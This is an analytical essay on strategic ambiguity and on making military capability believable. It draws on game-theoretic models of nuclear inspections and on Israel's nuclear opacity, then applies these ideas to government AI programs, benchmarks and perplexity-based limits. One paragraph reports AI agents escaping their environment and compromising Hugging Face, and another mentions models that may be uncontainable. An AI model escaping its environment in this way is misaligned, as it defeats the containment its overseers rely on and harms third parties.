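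## Leaving others unsure: strategic ambiguity

Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe in missiles he did not have. A state can also try to keep its rivals unsure of what it has. A well-known result in economics suggests that this should fail. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can cheaply prove the quality of its goods gains little by keeping quiet, because customers will assume the worst.

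### Why silence should expose a weak state

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart lists one model with a low lifetime cost. A wary customer will wonder about the figures the salesman did not bring.

The same reasoning applies to military strength. Suppose five states have strengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove its strength without giving anything up, and each wants to look strong. If all five stay silent, a rival will assume that each has the average strength, 3. The states with 4 and 5 then gain by proving what they have. The rival now knows that the silent states have 1, 2 or 3, so it lowers its estimate to 2, and the state with 3 comes forward. The estimate falls to 1.5, and the state with 2 comes forward too. Only the weakest state is still silent, so the rival can work out exactly how weak it is. Economists call this process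 unraveling.

Unraveling requires that states can easily prove their strength. The rival must also know that the silent state has evidence it could show, since otherwise silence may only mean that it has none. Finally, every state must gain by looking stronger. In Slantchev's model, strong states do not, because a rival that recognizes their strength will arm. Another reason to avoid looking strong is that the rival may take the weapons as a sign of bad intentions.

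### A small state that can refuse inspectors

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that is known to be armed and a small power that starts without advanced weapons. The small power may be normal, wanting weapons mainly for defense, or "crazy", meaning that it might, for example, share them with terrorists. Both types act rationally. Inspectors can establish whether the small power has weapons, but not which type it is.

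The game has five steps:

1. The big power privately learns how much it would gain from an attack, and the small power learns whether it is normal or dangerous.
2. The big power sends a message, which is cheap talk.
3. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program.
4. The small power learns whether the program worked, then admits or refuses inspectors, who publish what they find.
5. The big power decides whether to attack.

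The table gives the payoffs without the costs of the program and the inspection. The big power gains a from attacking, where a may be negative, and loses c if the small power has advanced weapons. If it leaves an armed small power alone, it loses d from having to live with those weapons. The small power loses L if attacked, but having the weapons reduces that loss by g.

| | The small power is armed | The small power is unarmed |
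|---|---|---|
| **The big power attacks** | Big power: a − c; small power: g − L | Big power: a; small power: −L |
| **The big power holds back** | Big power: −d; small power: 0 if normal, a benefit if dangerous | 0 for both |

Suppose that c is 5 and that one small power in ten is dangerous. If the big power lives with an armed small power, it loses 1 if the small power is normal and 10 if it is dangerous, or 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average. A big power that knows the small power has weapons therefore gets a − 5 from attacking and an average of −1.9 from not attacking, so it attacks only if a is above 3.1.

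This gives three types of big power. A dove, with *a* below 0, would not attack even an unarmed state. An opportunist, with *a* between 0 and 3.1, attacks an unarmed state but not an armed one. A hawk, with *a* above 3.1, attacks either way.

Now suppose the big power does not know whether the small power has weapons and puts the chance at one half. That estimate is correct if both normal and dangerous states always try to build weapons and half of the programs succeed. The big power then compares a − 2.5 with −0.95, so opportunists with a below 1.55 hold back. The uncertainty gives an unarmed state some protection, which Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt".

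If states normally refuse inspectors, an armed state says nothing, even though the unraveling argument implies that it should prove it has weapons and so deter every opportunist up to 3.1. The big power would ask why this state had let inspectors in. A dangerous state values its weapons more in peacetime, so it gains more from anything that prevents an attack, and the big power could reasonably conclude that it faces a dangerous state. It would then compare a − 5 with −10 and attack whenever a is above −5. Even a mild dove, with an a of −3, would attack. An unarmed state also says nothing, since it has obvious reasons to keep inspectors out.

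### How inspections can lead to more weapons

An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. Baliga and Sjöström find three that matter when inspections cost very little.

Under full disclosure, the big power always learns whether the small power is armed. Every armed state provides proof of its weapons, so doing so doesn't look suspicious, and the big power still believes that one in ten is dangerous. Both normal and dangerous states try to build weapons, because opportunists will attack any state they know to be unarmed. Under full ambiguity, no state admits inspectors, and dangerous states still build weapons but normal ones may not.

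Another invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 4, so that 20% of big powers are doves, 62% opportunists and 18% hawks. If attacked, the small power loses 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. A weapons program costs 2.8 and works half the time, and inspections are free.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
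| A normal state tries to build weapons | 100% | 42% |
| The small power ends up armed | 50% | 24% |
| The big power attacks if the small power is armed | 18% | 70% |
| The big power attacks if the small power is unarmed | 80% | 70% |
| The big power attacks, overall | 49% | 70% |

Under full disclosure, a normal state without a program expects to lose 80% of 10, or 8. With a program it expects to lose 6.98, including the program's cost, so it builds. Under full ambiguity it expects to lose 7 whether or not it builds, and it builds 42% of the time. If normal states built less often than that, the big power would attack more often and they would do better to build, while if they built more often, the big power would attack less often and they would do better not to.

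Forcing inspectors on the small power therefore roughly doubles the chance that it ends up armed, even though the inspectors never make a mistake. The big power cannot credibly promise to spare a state that inspectors have found unarmed, but it can give the small power some of the safety the promise would provide by choosing not to inspect.

In this example, ambiguity leads to fewer weapons but more attacks by the big power. Some of the states it attacks are armed, and it would have left them alone had it known. The small power is almost equally badly off with or without ambiguity, while every type of big power does at least slightly better with it. Baliga and Sjöström show that with other numbers ambiguity can also help the small power, or can make some opportunists worse off.

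Ambiguity reduces arming only when a weapons program is neither too expensive nor too cheap. If a program is expensive enough, a normal state will not build one even when everyone can see it is unarmed, and the usual case for inspections is correct. If a program is very cheap, a normal state will build one whether or not inspectors come. With the numbers above, ambiguity makes a difference when the program costs between about 2 and 3.

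In the remaining equilibrium, which Baliga and Sjöström call mixed inspections, the big power's message matters. Opportunists in the middle of the range want to know whether the small power is armed, so they send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections. The small power responds by trying to build weapons and showing them if it succeeds. Doves and hawks have already made up their minds and would prefer an unarmed opponent, so both send a conciliatory message. The small power can't tell which of the two sent it, so if hawks are too common compared with doves, the message no longer reassures it and this equilibrium disappears.

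### Doubts about the result

The most important assumption is that inspectors are perfect. If they sometimes missed weapons, an opportunist would still have some doubt after a clean report, so an unarmed state would lose less of its protection by admitting inspectors. Forced inspection should then cause less additional arming than in the model. This is an inference, since Baliga and Sjöström do not analyze imperfect inspectors.

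Baliga and Sjöström also assume that a program either works or fails, and that an attack removes the threat. They acknowledge that real weapons programs take several steps, and that a state partway through may be open to attack even if a finished arsenal would protect it. In the model, weapons bring a normal state no prestige, but a government that wanted prestige would have a reason to show them. The model gives a 42% chance that the government builds weapons, but Baliga and Sjöström argue that it need not decide at random. If outsiders are unsure what the program would cost, a government that knows its own costs can make a firm decision that they cannot predict.

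Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, are more skeptical. In their models the big power can also pay the small one to give up its weapons verifiably. They find that deterrence by doubt is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that inspections more often lead to peace without new weapons. The big power is more willing to pay when it can check what it is buying, so uncertainty may not help a small power extract money. Benson and Wen also assume that a weapon in the hands of a normal state does not harm the big power in peacetime, whereas Baliga and Sjöström assume that any new arsenal does.

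Benson and Wen also ask why, if ambiguity is so useful, 190 countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections of nuclear facilities. When they wrote, only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were outside it. The treaty's wide membership is a fair challenge to any broad claim that ambiguity is useful, but it is weaker evidence about the few states that seriously fear an attack, because most members probably had a nuclear ally or little need to deter attackers by keeping them unsure.

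### Two adversaries who fear opposite things

A state may need ambiguity because proof of either weakness or strength could provoke an attack. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country facing one adversary that is inclined to attack if the country is weak and another that is inclined to attack preemptively if the country is developing a strong military.

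For example, suppose a neighbor will invade unless it sees at least a 30% chance that the country has a powerful weapon, while a distant great power will bomb the country if it puts that chance above 60%. If both think the chance is 45%, neither attacks. These figures are invented, but they help explain why Hummel's conditions for ambiguity involve the adversaries' hawkishness and the accuracy of their intelligence. A more hawkish neighbor might invade unless it saw at least a 50% chance, and a more hawkish great power might bomb at 40%, so no shared estimate would prevent both attacks. Accurate intelligence also undermines ambiguity because it moves an adversary's estimate toward 0% or 100%.

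Governments have sometimes given strategic reasons for leaving others unsure about their weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite a North Korean vice foreign minister who told visiting American scientists that Washington might act against his country if they reported that it already had nuclear weapons. They also cite Saddam Hussein, who refused to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies.

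### Israel's nuclear weapons

Israel has never confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons. In November 2026 two American researchers, Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle, estimated that it has 90 warheads, the same number as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*.

At first, foreign governments really were unsure. *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, says that in early 1960 American diplomats in a helicopter noticed a large building site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, and their Israeli escort told them it was a textile factory. American inspectors later visited the site but never found the underground plant that made plutonium for bombs. According to a 2024 Israeli documentary, officials walled off the plant's elevator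 before the inspectors arrived.

These inspectors fell far short of the perfect inspectors in Baliga and Sjöström's model, and Washington was partly responsible. The last visit took place in 1969, when Israel had had a nuclear device for about two years. According to an account in *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, members of the team complained that their own government would not support a real inspection in which they could ask the relevant questions.

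Since 1965 Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) describes how Israel and the United States disagreed about that word while negotiating the sale of American Phantom jets in November 1968. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador, gave his personal view that a country introduced a weapon only by testing it or publicly acknowledging it. Paul Warnke, the American negotiator, thought that having all the physical parts was enough. The two governments agreed on the sale anyway, and each kept its own definition.

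Early in 1969 Warnke urged the new defense secretary to press Israel to stop its work on nuclear weapons, and senior Pentagon officials agreed. One of them, David Packard, warned that doing nothing would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, shared some of their concern but thought secrecy might be enough. In a draft memorandum that July he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage.

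President Nixon met Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, alone on September 26, 1969. No record of the conversation has turned up, but later documents suggest she promised not to test Israel's nuclear weapons, declare them or make them visible. The White House then dropped its pressure and ended the annual visits to Dimona, without telling lower-level officials. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced it did. Officials feared that such a statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact".

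That remark helps explain how Israel's policy differs from deterrence by doubt. A former technician exposed the work at Dimona in 1986, according to NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own*. Few people have doubted since then that the weapons exist. The historian Avner Cohen prefers to call the policy opacity. According to a summary of his 2010 book by the Federation of American Scientists, the policy gave Israel the benefits of deterrence without the political and strategic consequences of open disclosure. Israel's enemies believe the weapons exist, which is enough to deter them, but other governments can avoid responding because Israel has not acknowledged having them.

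An announcement would make this harder. It might trigger American sanctions or bans on arms sales meant to punish countries that seek the bomb, according to the CNN report. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told CNN that it might also increase the pressure on other countries in the region to follow. Israel therefore had a version of Hummel's problem, because it wanted to frighten its neighbors without provoking an ally. In Israel's case, though, the ally knew the truth and agreed to keep quiet about it.

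Opacity appears to have served Israel well with Washington, since Israel received the jets and kept the weapons. Its value as a deterrent is harder to judge. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973 even though American intelligence thought Israel had a bomb or was close to having one. According to INSS, an Israeli research institute, some Israelis favor open deterrence partly because ambiguity did not stop Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran from starting nuclear projects. It didn't, but an open arsenal may not have stopped them either, and on Kroenig's reasoning it might have encouraged them.

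Secrecy also causes problems at home and for allies. The Arms Control Association's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, a review of Cohen's book, calls the book an indictment of an undemocratic system, because Israel has nothing like the scrutiny that Congress gives American nuclear weapons. In May 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, 30 Democratic members of Congress asked for more openness about the Israeli program. Joaquin Castro, who led them, argued it is dangerous to fight alongside a country without knowing when it would use nuclear weapons. When Castro pressed Secretary of State Marco Rubio in June, Rubio said that most of the world "assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons.

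Some Israelis now want a change as well. The BESA Center (2026), another Israeli research institute, published a call for Israel to move promptly but gradually from ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure", because Iran does not yet have the bomb and Israel may need to deter it more explicitly.

Iran shows the risk of having a visible program but no weapon. It had much of the technology for a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it, roughly the position that Baliga and Sjöström thought might be the most exposed. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons* reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, a former Iranian defense minister, said he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. But an attempt then might have brought an attack sooner.

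### Applying the argument to AI

SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the world's nuclear weapons, describes growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into their nuclear command systems. It does not suggest that governments are using this uncertainty to deter anyone. The models above are not about AI, so the comparisons that follow are inferences.

Rivals have little reason to treat silence about AI as a sign of weakness. A government with a powerful classified model has no easy and trusted way to prove what the model can do without revealing secrets. So unraveling, in which the strongest states disclose first and the silence of the rest then looks like weakness, is unlikely to start. A state with a mediocre program can therefore hide among states with good ones.

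Inspectors also have less time than they would with nuclear weapons. A state can start using a model to attack computer networks within days of finishing its training, while a foreign government might need months to confirm that the model exists. A state with large data centers would therefore leave its rivals unsure what it has, even if it wanted to be open. It would have trouble reaching Baliga and Sjöström's full disclosure because no inspectors could report the result in time.

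Ambiguity is also less likely to discourage states from building military AI. In the model, a normal state may skip a weapons program because doubt about whether it has one protects it anyway. But a state that builds data centers for its economy pays little extra for a military program, and when a program is cheap, a normal state builds it whether or not others can see it. The best argument for tolerating ambiguity, that it can reduce arming, therefore probably does not hold for AI in general, though it may hold for specialized military systems with no commercial use.

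AI developers also keep improving their systems after a first success. A nuclear arsenal can grow, but the first few bombs already provide much of the deterrence. A state with a strong AI system may use it to develop a stronger one, so a rival has to consider how much it will lose next year by holding back. In the example above, the big power expected to lose 1.9 by living with an armed small power. If it expects that loss to rise to 4, known weapons deter it only when its gain from attacking is below 1, instead of 3.1. Once the expected loss passes 5, even some doves would attack. An AI program that deters attack today could provoke one later without any change in its owner's intentions, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving would make the timing hard to predict.

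Baliga and Sjöström's dangerous type was a government that might hand weapons to terrorists. With AI, it may instead be a well-meaning government that has built a system it cannot control. Reports in November 2026 that leading American companies have models they may be unable to contain make this fear plausible. If the big power thinks the chance of danger is 30% instead of 10%, its expected loss from holding back rises to 3.7, and known weapons deter it only when its gain is below 1.3. If it thinks the chance is above about 44%, showing the system makes an attack more likely than showing that there is none.

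A government in this position may not know whether it is the dangerous type. In the model, revealing weapons looks suspicious because a dangerous state knows that it is dangerous and values its weapons more. But an uncontrollable AI system would also endanger the government that built it, so a government that discovered the problem might want to warn others and ask for help. Its rivals would then have less reason to treat openness as a bad sign. A state might gain by publishing evidence that it can control its systems while staying vague about how powerful they are, but the evidence would have to convince rivals who know the government could be sincerely mistaken.

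An attack might not remove the danger, because the target could have copies of the model elsewhere, and a strike on a data center might destroy the equipment that was keeping an unsafe system contained. If an attack removed only half of the expected cost of 1.9, the big power would need a gain of more than 4.05 to attack, instead of 3.1. That higher threshold makes ambiguity somewhat safer for the state that practices it, but everyone else still faces the danger.

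A middle power could well face two adversaries of the kind Hummel describes. It might want a hostile neighbor to fear its AI tools for attacking networks, but not want to alarm the United States into cutting off the chips it depends on. Vagueness could help it with both, but would work badly if the American companies that supplied its chips or ran its data centers could see how it was using them.

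Israel's kind of opacity would be easier to copy than deterrence by doubt, because it does not require deceiving anyone. A state could refuse to confirm uses of AI that every major intelligence service already knew about. It could also promise not to be the first to "deploy" some dangerous kind of AI, then decide that a model running only on its own classified networks does not count as deployed. But Israel never had to test its weapons openly or use them, and it needed Washington's cooperation for more than half a century. A state that uses its AI systems every day leaves traces on other countries' networks, and the governments that find them may complain rather than keep quiet.

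## Making a claim about AI capability believable

A state can leave its rivals unsure without proving anything, but to deter them with AI it must convince them that the AI exists and works, which is harder than it was with missiles. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that AI's opacity and governments' reasons for secrecy make it especially hard to signal strength by revealing or brandishing a system. Companies keep their models and training data private, and even the engineers who built a model often can't trace why it gave a particular answer.

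### Why AI is harder to prove than missiles

Fears of a missile gap ended once American satellites had photographed enough of the places where Soviet launchers could be. Satellites can't photograph a model, and counting copies would reveal little, because copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Lonergan compares AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons, since it mostly improves other things, such as drones, intelligence analysis and planning. A rival that sees a state's drones improve can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from AI.

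Performance also depends on the task and the environment. A missile that flies 8,000 kilometers in a test will fly about as far in a war, but a model that breaks into practice networks may fail against a real one with alert defenders. The same model can score differently with different tools and settings. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's in December 2026, it tested its own in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心.

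Sometimes a government can't prove to a rival how good its AI system is because it doesn't know itself. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the example of AI that detects missile launches. Its designers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from.

Demonstrations can mislead because the state usually chooses what to show. Suppose a system can break into one protected network in ten. If the state tries 20 networks, it has an 88% chance of at least one success, which it can film and publish. Human hackers could also secretly do the work credited to the AI. A demonstration is more convincing if the audience picks the task. If a rival picked five networks, this system would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking into all five, but few governments would let a rival choose.

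Proving a capability may also reveal how it works. The United States could fly a stealth aircraft in public without explaining the technology, but a government that shows a rival a software flaw can soon no longer exploit it. A state can also make a system look weaker than it is, so a poor performance doesn't prove that the system is weak.

Rivals may start from mistaken beliefs about the technology. Horowitz describes "hype periods", when people think a new technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. He is writing mainly about the systems' users, but foreign governments could plausibly make the same mistakes. A weak state might then convince rivals during a hype period that a barely working system is effective, while a strong state might struggle to convince them during a trust gap, even with good evidence.

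### Which signals a weaker state could fake

The table compares seven ways to back up a claim. Its judgments are inferences, because no study has tested these methods on real governments with secret AI.

| Signal | Could a weaker state fake it? | What does it cost a strong state? |
|---|---|---|
| Official statement | Yes, easily | Almost nothing |
| Score on a published test | Yes, by training on the answers | Little |
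| Public release of a strong model | Hardly, unless it copies a foreign one | Rivals can use the model and learn from it |
| Live demonstration | Yes, if it chooses the task | Clues about the method |
| Use in combat or cyber operations | It can't easily fake the damage, but it can exaggerate the AI's part in it | Exposed methods and possible retaliation |
| Disclosure to selected allies | Only if it can fool them | A risk of leaks |
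| Visible spending on chips and power | It can't fake the spending, but it can exaggerate the results | Billions of dollars |

Test scores become weaker evidence of capability as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. A state that claimed 99% would therefore reveal that it had cheated or lied, while a claim of 92% would show only that its model was level with everyone else's.

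The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score and doesn't reach a ceiling as single tests do, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The score is still imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of about 152 to 158. A two-point lead would therefore be weak evidence that a government's model was more capable, even if nobody had cheated.

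A public release is much harder to fake, because outsiders can test the model on their own problems. A weaker state could train a model on a foreign model's answers and release it, which would show that the state had caught up but not that it could build the next model. Release works better for general models than for weapons, since a government won't release its best tool for attacking networks.

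A mathematical proof is a nearly ideal demonstration. Mathematicians could check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without access to the unreleased model behind it, and a weak system could hardly have produced it. A government could publish a similar result from a classified model and reveal almost nothing about how the model works. Rivals would learn that the model reasons extremely well, but not whether it can do military tasks such as finding submarines.

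Real operations are convincing when they are unlikely to have been staged. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment in the summer of 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few people would suspect OpenAI of staging the break-in, because it embarrassed the company and led it to pause part of its development. A government can't plan such an accident, and if it attacks on purpose, it has to choose between staying anonymous and taking the credit. In a war, rivals can see that a target has been destroyed, but they can't tell whether AI, a spy or a good pilot was responsible.

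Allies can examine a system more closely than a rival can. Their praise alone is weak evidence, because they also gain if the rival is afraid. It would be stronger evidence if an ally acted on what it had seen, for example by canceling an expensive program of its own.

Large data centers prove less about a state's models than outsiders used to assume. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the state of the art, and that he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 30,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about three months, and 100,000 could do them in about one month. A satellite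 photograph of the larger center would not show whether its owner had good algorithms or was wasting most of its chips.

Chips still matter despite McCandlish's figure. backslashN (2026) raised the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, and Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Developers also need chips for experiments and for making training data. A state with very few chips would therefore struggle to support a claim to lead the world in AI, though having many chips wouldn't prove such a claim.

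### What *Decoding Intentions* found

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) examines costly signals about AI, which it defines as statements or actions for which the sender will lose money, reputation or political support if it backs down or breaks its word. It divides them into four kinds.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models |
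| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing verification, accounting for the chips in data centers |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover some of them | Models that are easier to interpret, work on technical standards |

CSET applied these ideas to three cases: military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about developing and releasing language models. Democratic AI meant building human rights, civil liberties and privacy into the technology. CSET found that this message conveyed a lot about American values but could be costly in ways Washington had not intended. It risked alienating partners who didn't share those values and exposed the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

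Companies do much of the leading work in AI, and they may judge the cost of a signal differently from their own government or foreign competitors. A foreign official may also read a message into a decision a company made for commercial reasons. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that governments practice sending and reading signals in exercises with allies and competitors. It also suggests that a government and its companies can send a powerful signal by acting together.

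Most of these signals are better evidence of what a state intends than of what its AI can do. A public promise to keep humans in charge of a weapon may show restraint, but keeping the promise doesn't prove that the weapon works. Sunk costs come closer to proving capability, but a testing center costs roughly the same whether the systems inside are good or bad, so building one proves only that the state is serious.

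Signals of intent still matter for deterrence. Lonergan, drawing on Schelling, writes that a rival must believe it will be spared if it complies. AI can weaken that belief even as it makes the threat more credible. If a government lets software retaliate within seconds, a rival may doubt that anyone could call off the attack.

She also draws a lesson from cyberspace, where great powers have struggled to deter each other from building and using hacking tools in general but have been better at deterring specific attacks. By analogy, a government might succeed more with a narrow claim, such as that it can trace any attack on its power grid, than with a claim to lead the world in AI. A narrow claim is also easier to demonstrate.

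The companies sent costly signals of their own in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". In November Anthropic announced it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. Both decisions look like restraint, since a company that was only pretending to be cautious would not want to lose the time. They also advertise the models' capability, because a developer has little reason to fear a weak model.

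### Perplexity as a unit of measurement

AI has no unit that outsiders can count the way they counted missile launchers, but in late 2026 its leading developers began to argue over a candidate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they compare their models by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict what comes next in a huge collection of writing. They then test it on text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gives the correct words in a four-word test text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity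 of 2, and a perfect one would score 1.

Developers usually publish the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. A lower loss is better. In the example, it is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

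On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They backed perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

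Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his own company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The figures below show how much loss leaves out, using capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

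| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models each had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found a similar pattern in models that anyone can download. Capability at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the capability of the best such models.

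Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit. They would benefit from a worse loss and would give up almost nothing to get one, because customers don't pay for loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the measure and want competent auditors to read the training methods and data. They still favor a perplexity limit, because it would slow development and the companies could improve it over time.

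Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers, partly because models split text into pieces called tokens in different ways. Suppose a model gives the word "unfold" a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If the model splits it into "un" and "fold" and gives each a probability of 1/2, the word is just as likely as before, but the perplexity is 2. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but each company used its own text and units, so the figures don't show that Anthropic is ahead.

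Even the trend within one company may mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits it tested on only a small amount of text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes in perplexity's favor that it has held up well while many other tests have become obsolete.

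The dispute matters differently for a state that wants to look strong. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. Limiting AI depends on knowing the most a model can do, whereas a state can deter a rival by convincing it that the state is at least strong enough to hurt it. Perplexity, which is calculated from loss, might therefore support a boast better than it supports a limit. This is an inference, and neither company made the argument.

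Unlike a company under a limit, a boasting state would cheat to make its model look better than it is. It could test the model on text the model had already seen, or choose text that is easy to predict. A rival could prevent this by supplying new text one word at a time and recording the probability the model gave each word before revealing that word. A weak model couldn't do well on this test. But the rival would see many of the model's predictions, which it could use to train its own model, and it still wouldn't know whether the state's model was useful in a war.

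Pachocki and McCandlish both said that publishing their figures put their companies at a competitive disadvantage. That may show good faith, but it isn't evidence that the figures are accurate, since competitors would have learned nothing useful from invented ones. The companies' figures are believable mainly because outsiders can test the released models and many employees would know about a lie. Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the companies and test unreleased models. A secret government program has no customers who can test its models, and the law stops its employees from publicly correcting false claims.

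### What commercial models already show

A government whose companies lead the world in AI may not need to prove much. Rivals can test many of those companies' best models themselves, and the companies now publish figures even for unreleased models. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model had a capability score of 186.3, while Fable 5.2, the best model it was selling, scored 179.4. An internal model from September already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still Anthropic's best released model in early December. A foreign analyst could estimate from these figures that Anthropic's public models were at least two months behind its private ones.

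On this view, any rival would assume that the American government can get models at least as good as the ones on sale. Announcing a secret program would add little to that belief and would draw attention to the program. The argument is strongest for general abilities such as programming and finding software flaws, which commercial models share with any secret model built on them.

A high score for a commercial model is weaker evidence of military strength. Lonergan cites work by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces mostly with organization, planning and logistics, not to replace human judgment in the confusion of war. The score doesn't show that a navy has connected the model to its sensors, given it good data or trained officers to use it. Rivals can also often buy the same model, so they know what the other country's companies can build but not whether its armed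 forces have an advantage.

A model's nationality may be unclear too. Epoch AI's data includes the United Kingdom in the entry for Gemini 3 Pro because its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, although its owner is American. Lonergan adds that any strategy of deterrence with AI will depend on the cooperation of private companies. A rival that has seen a company refuse military work may think highly of the company's models but still doubt that the military can use them in a crisis.

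A state without a leading AI company will find it harder to make its claims believable. Its rivals have no public model from which to judge its secret ones, and they may reasonably doubt that a country that can't build a good commercial model has an excellent classified one. A statement or a filmed demonstration probably won't persuade them. The state may have to use the capability in a real operation or publish a result that nobody else can match.

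## How hidden and inflated capabilities shape beliefs about an AI arms race

A claim about secret AI changes what a rival builds only after the rival's analysts use it to estimate capabilities and the rival's government sets a budget based on that estimate. False claims can have this effect too, and a state that says nothing can frighten its rivals as much as one that boasts.

### From a claim to a budget

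Analysts assessing a rival's AI start with what they can see: data centers, chip purchases, research papers, commercial models and officials' speeches. They see much less of how the rival's armed forces use AI, so they have to make assumptions, for instance that secret programs are at least as good as public ones. During the missile gap, American analysts similarly assumed that the Soviets would build about as many missiles as they could.

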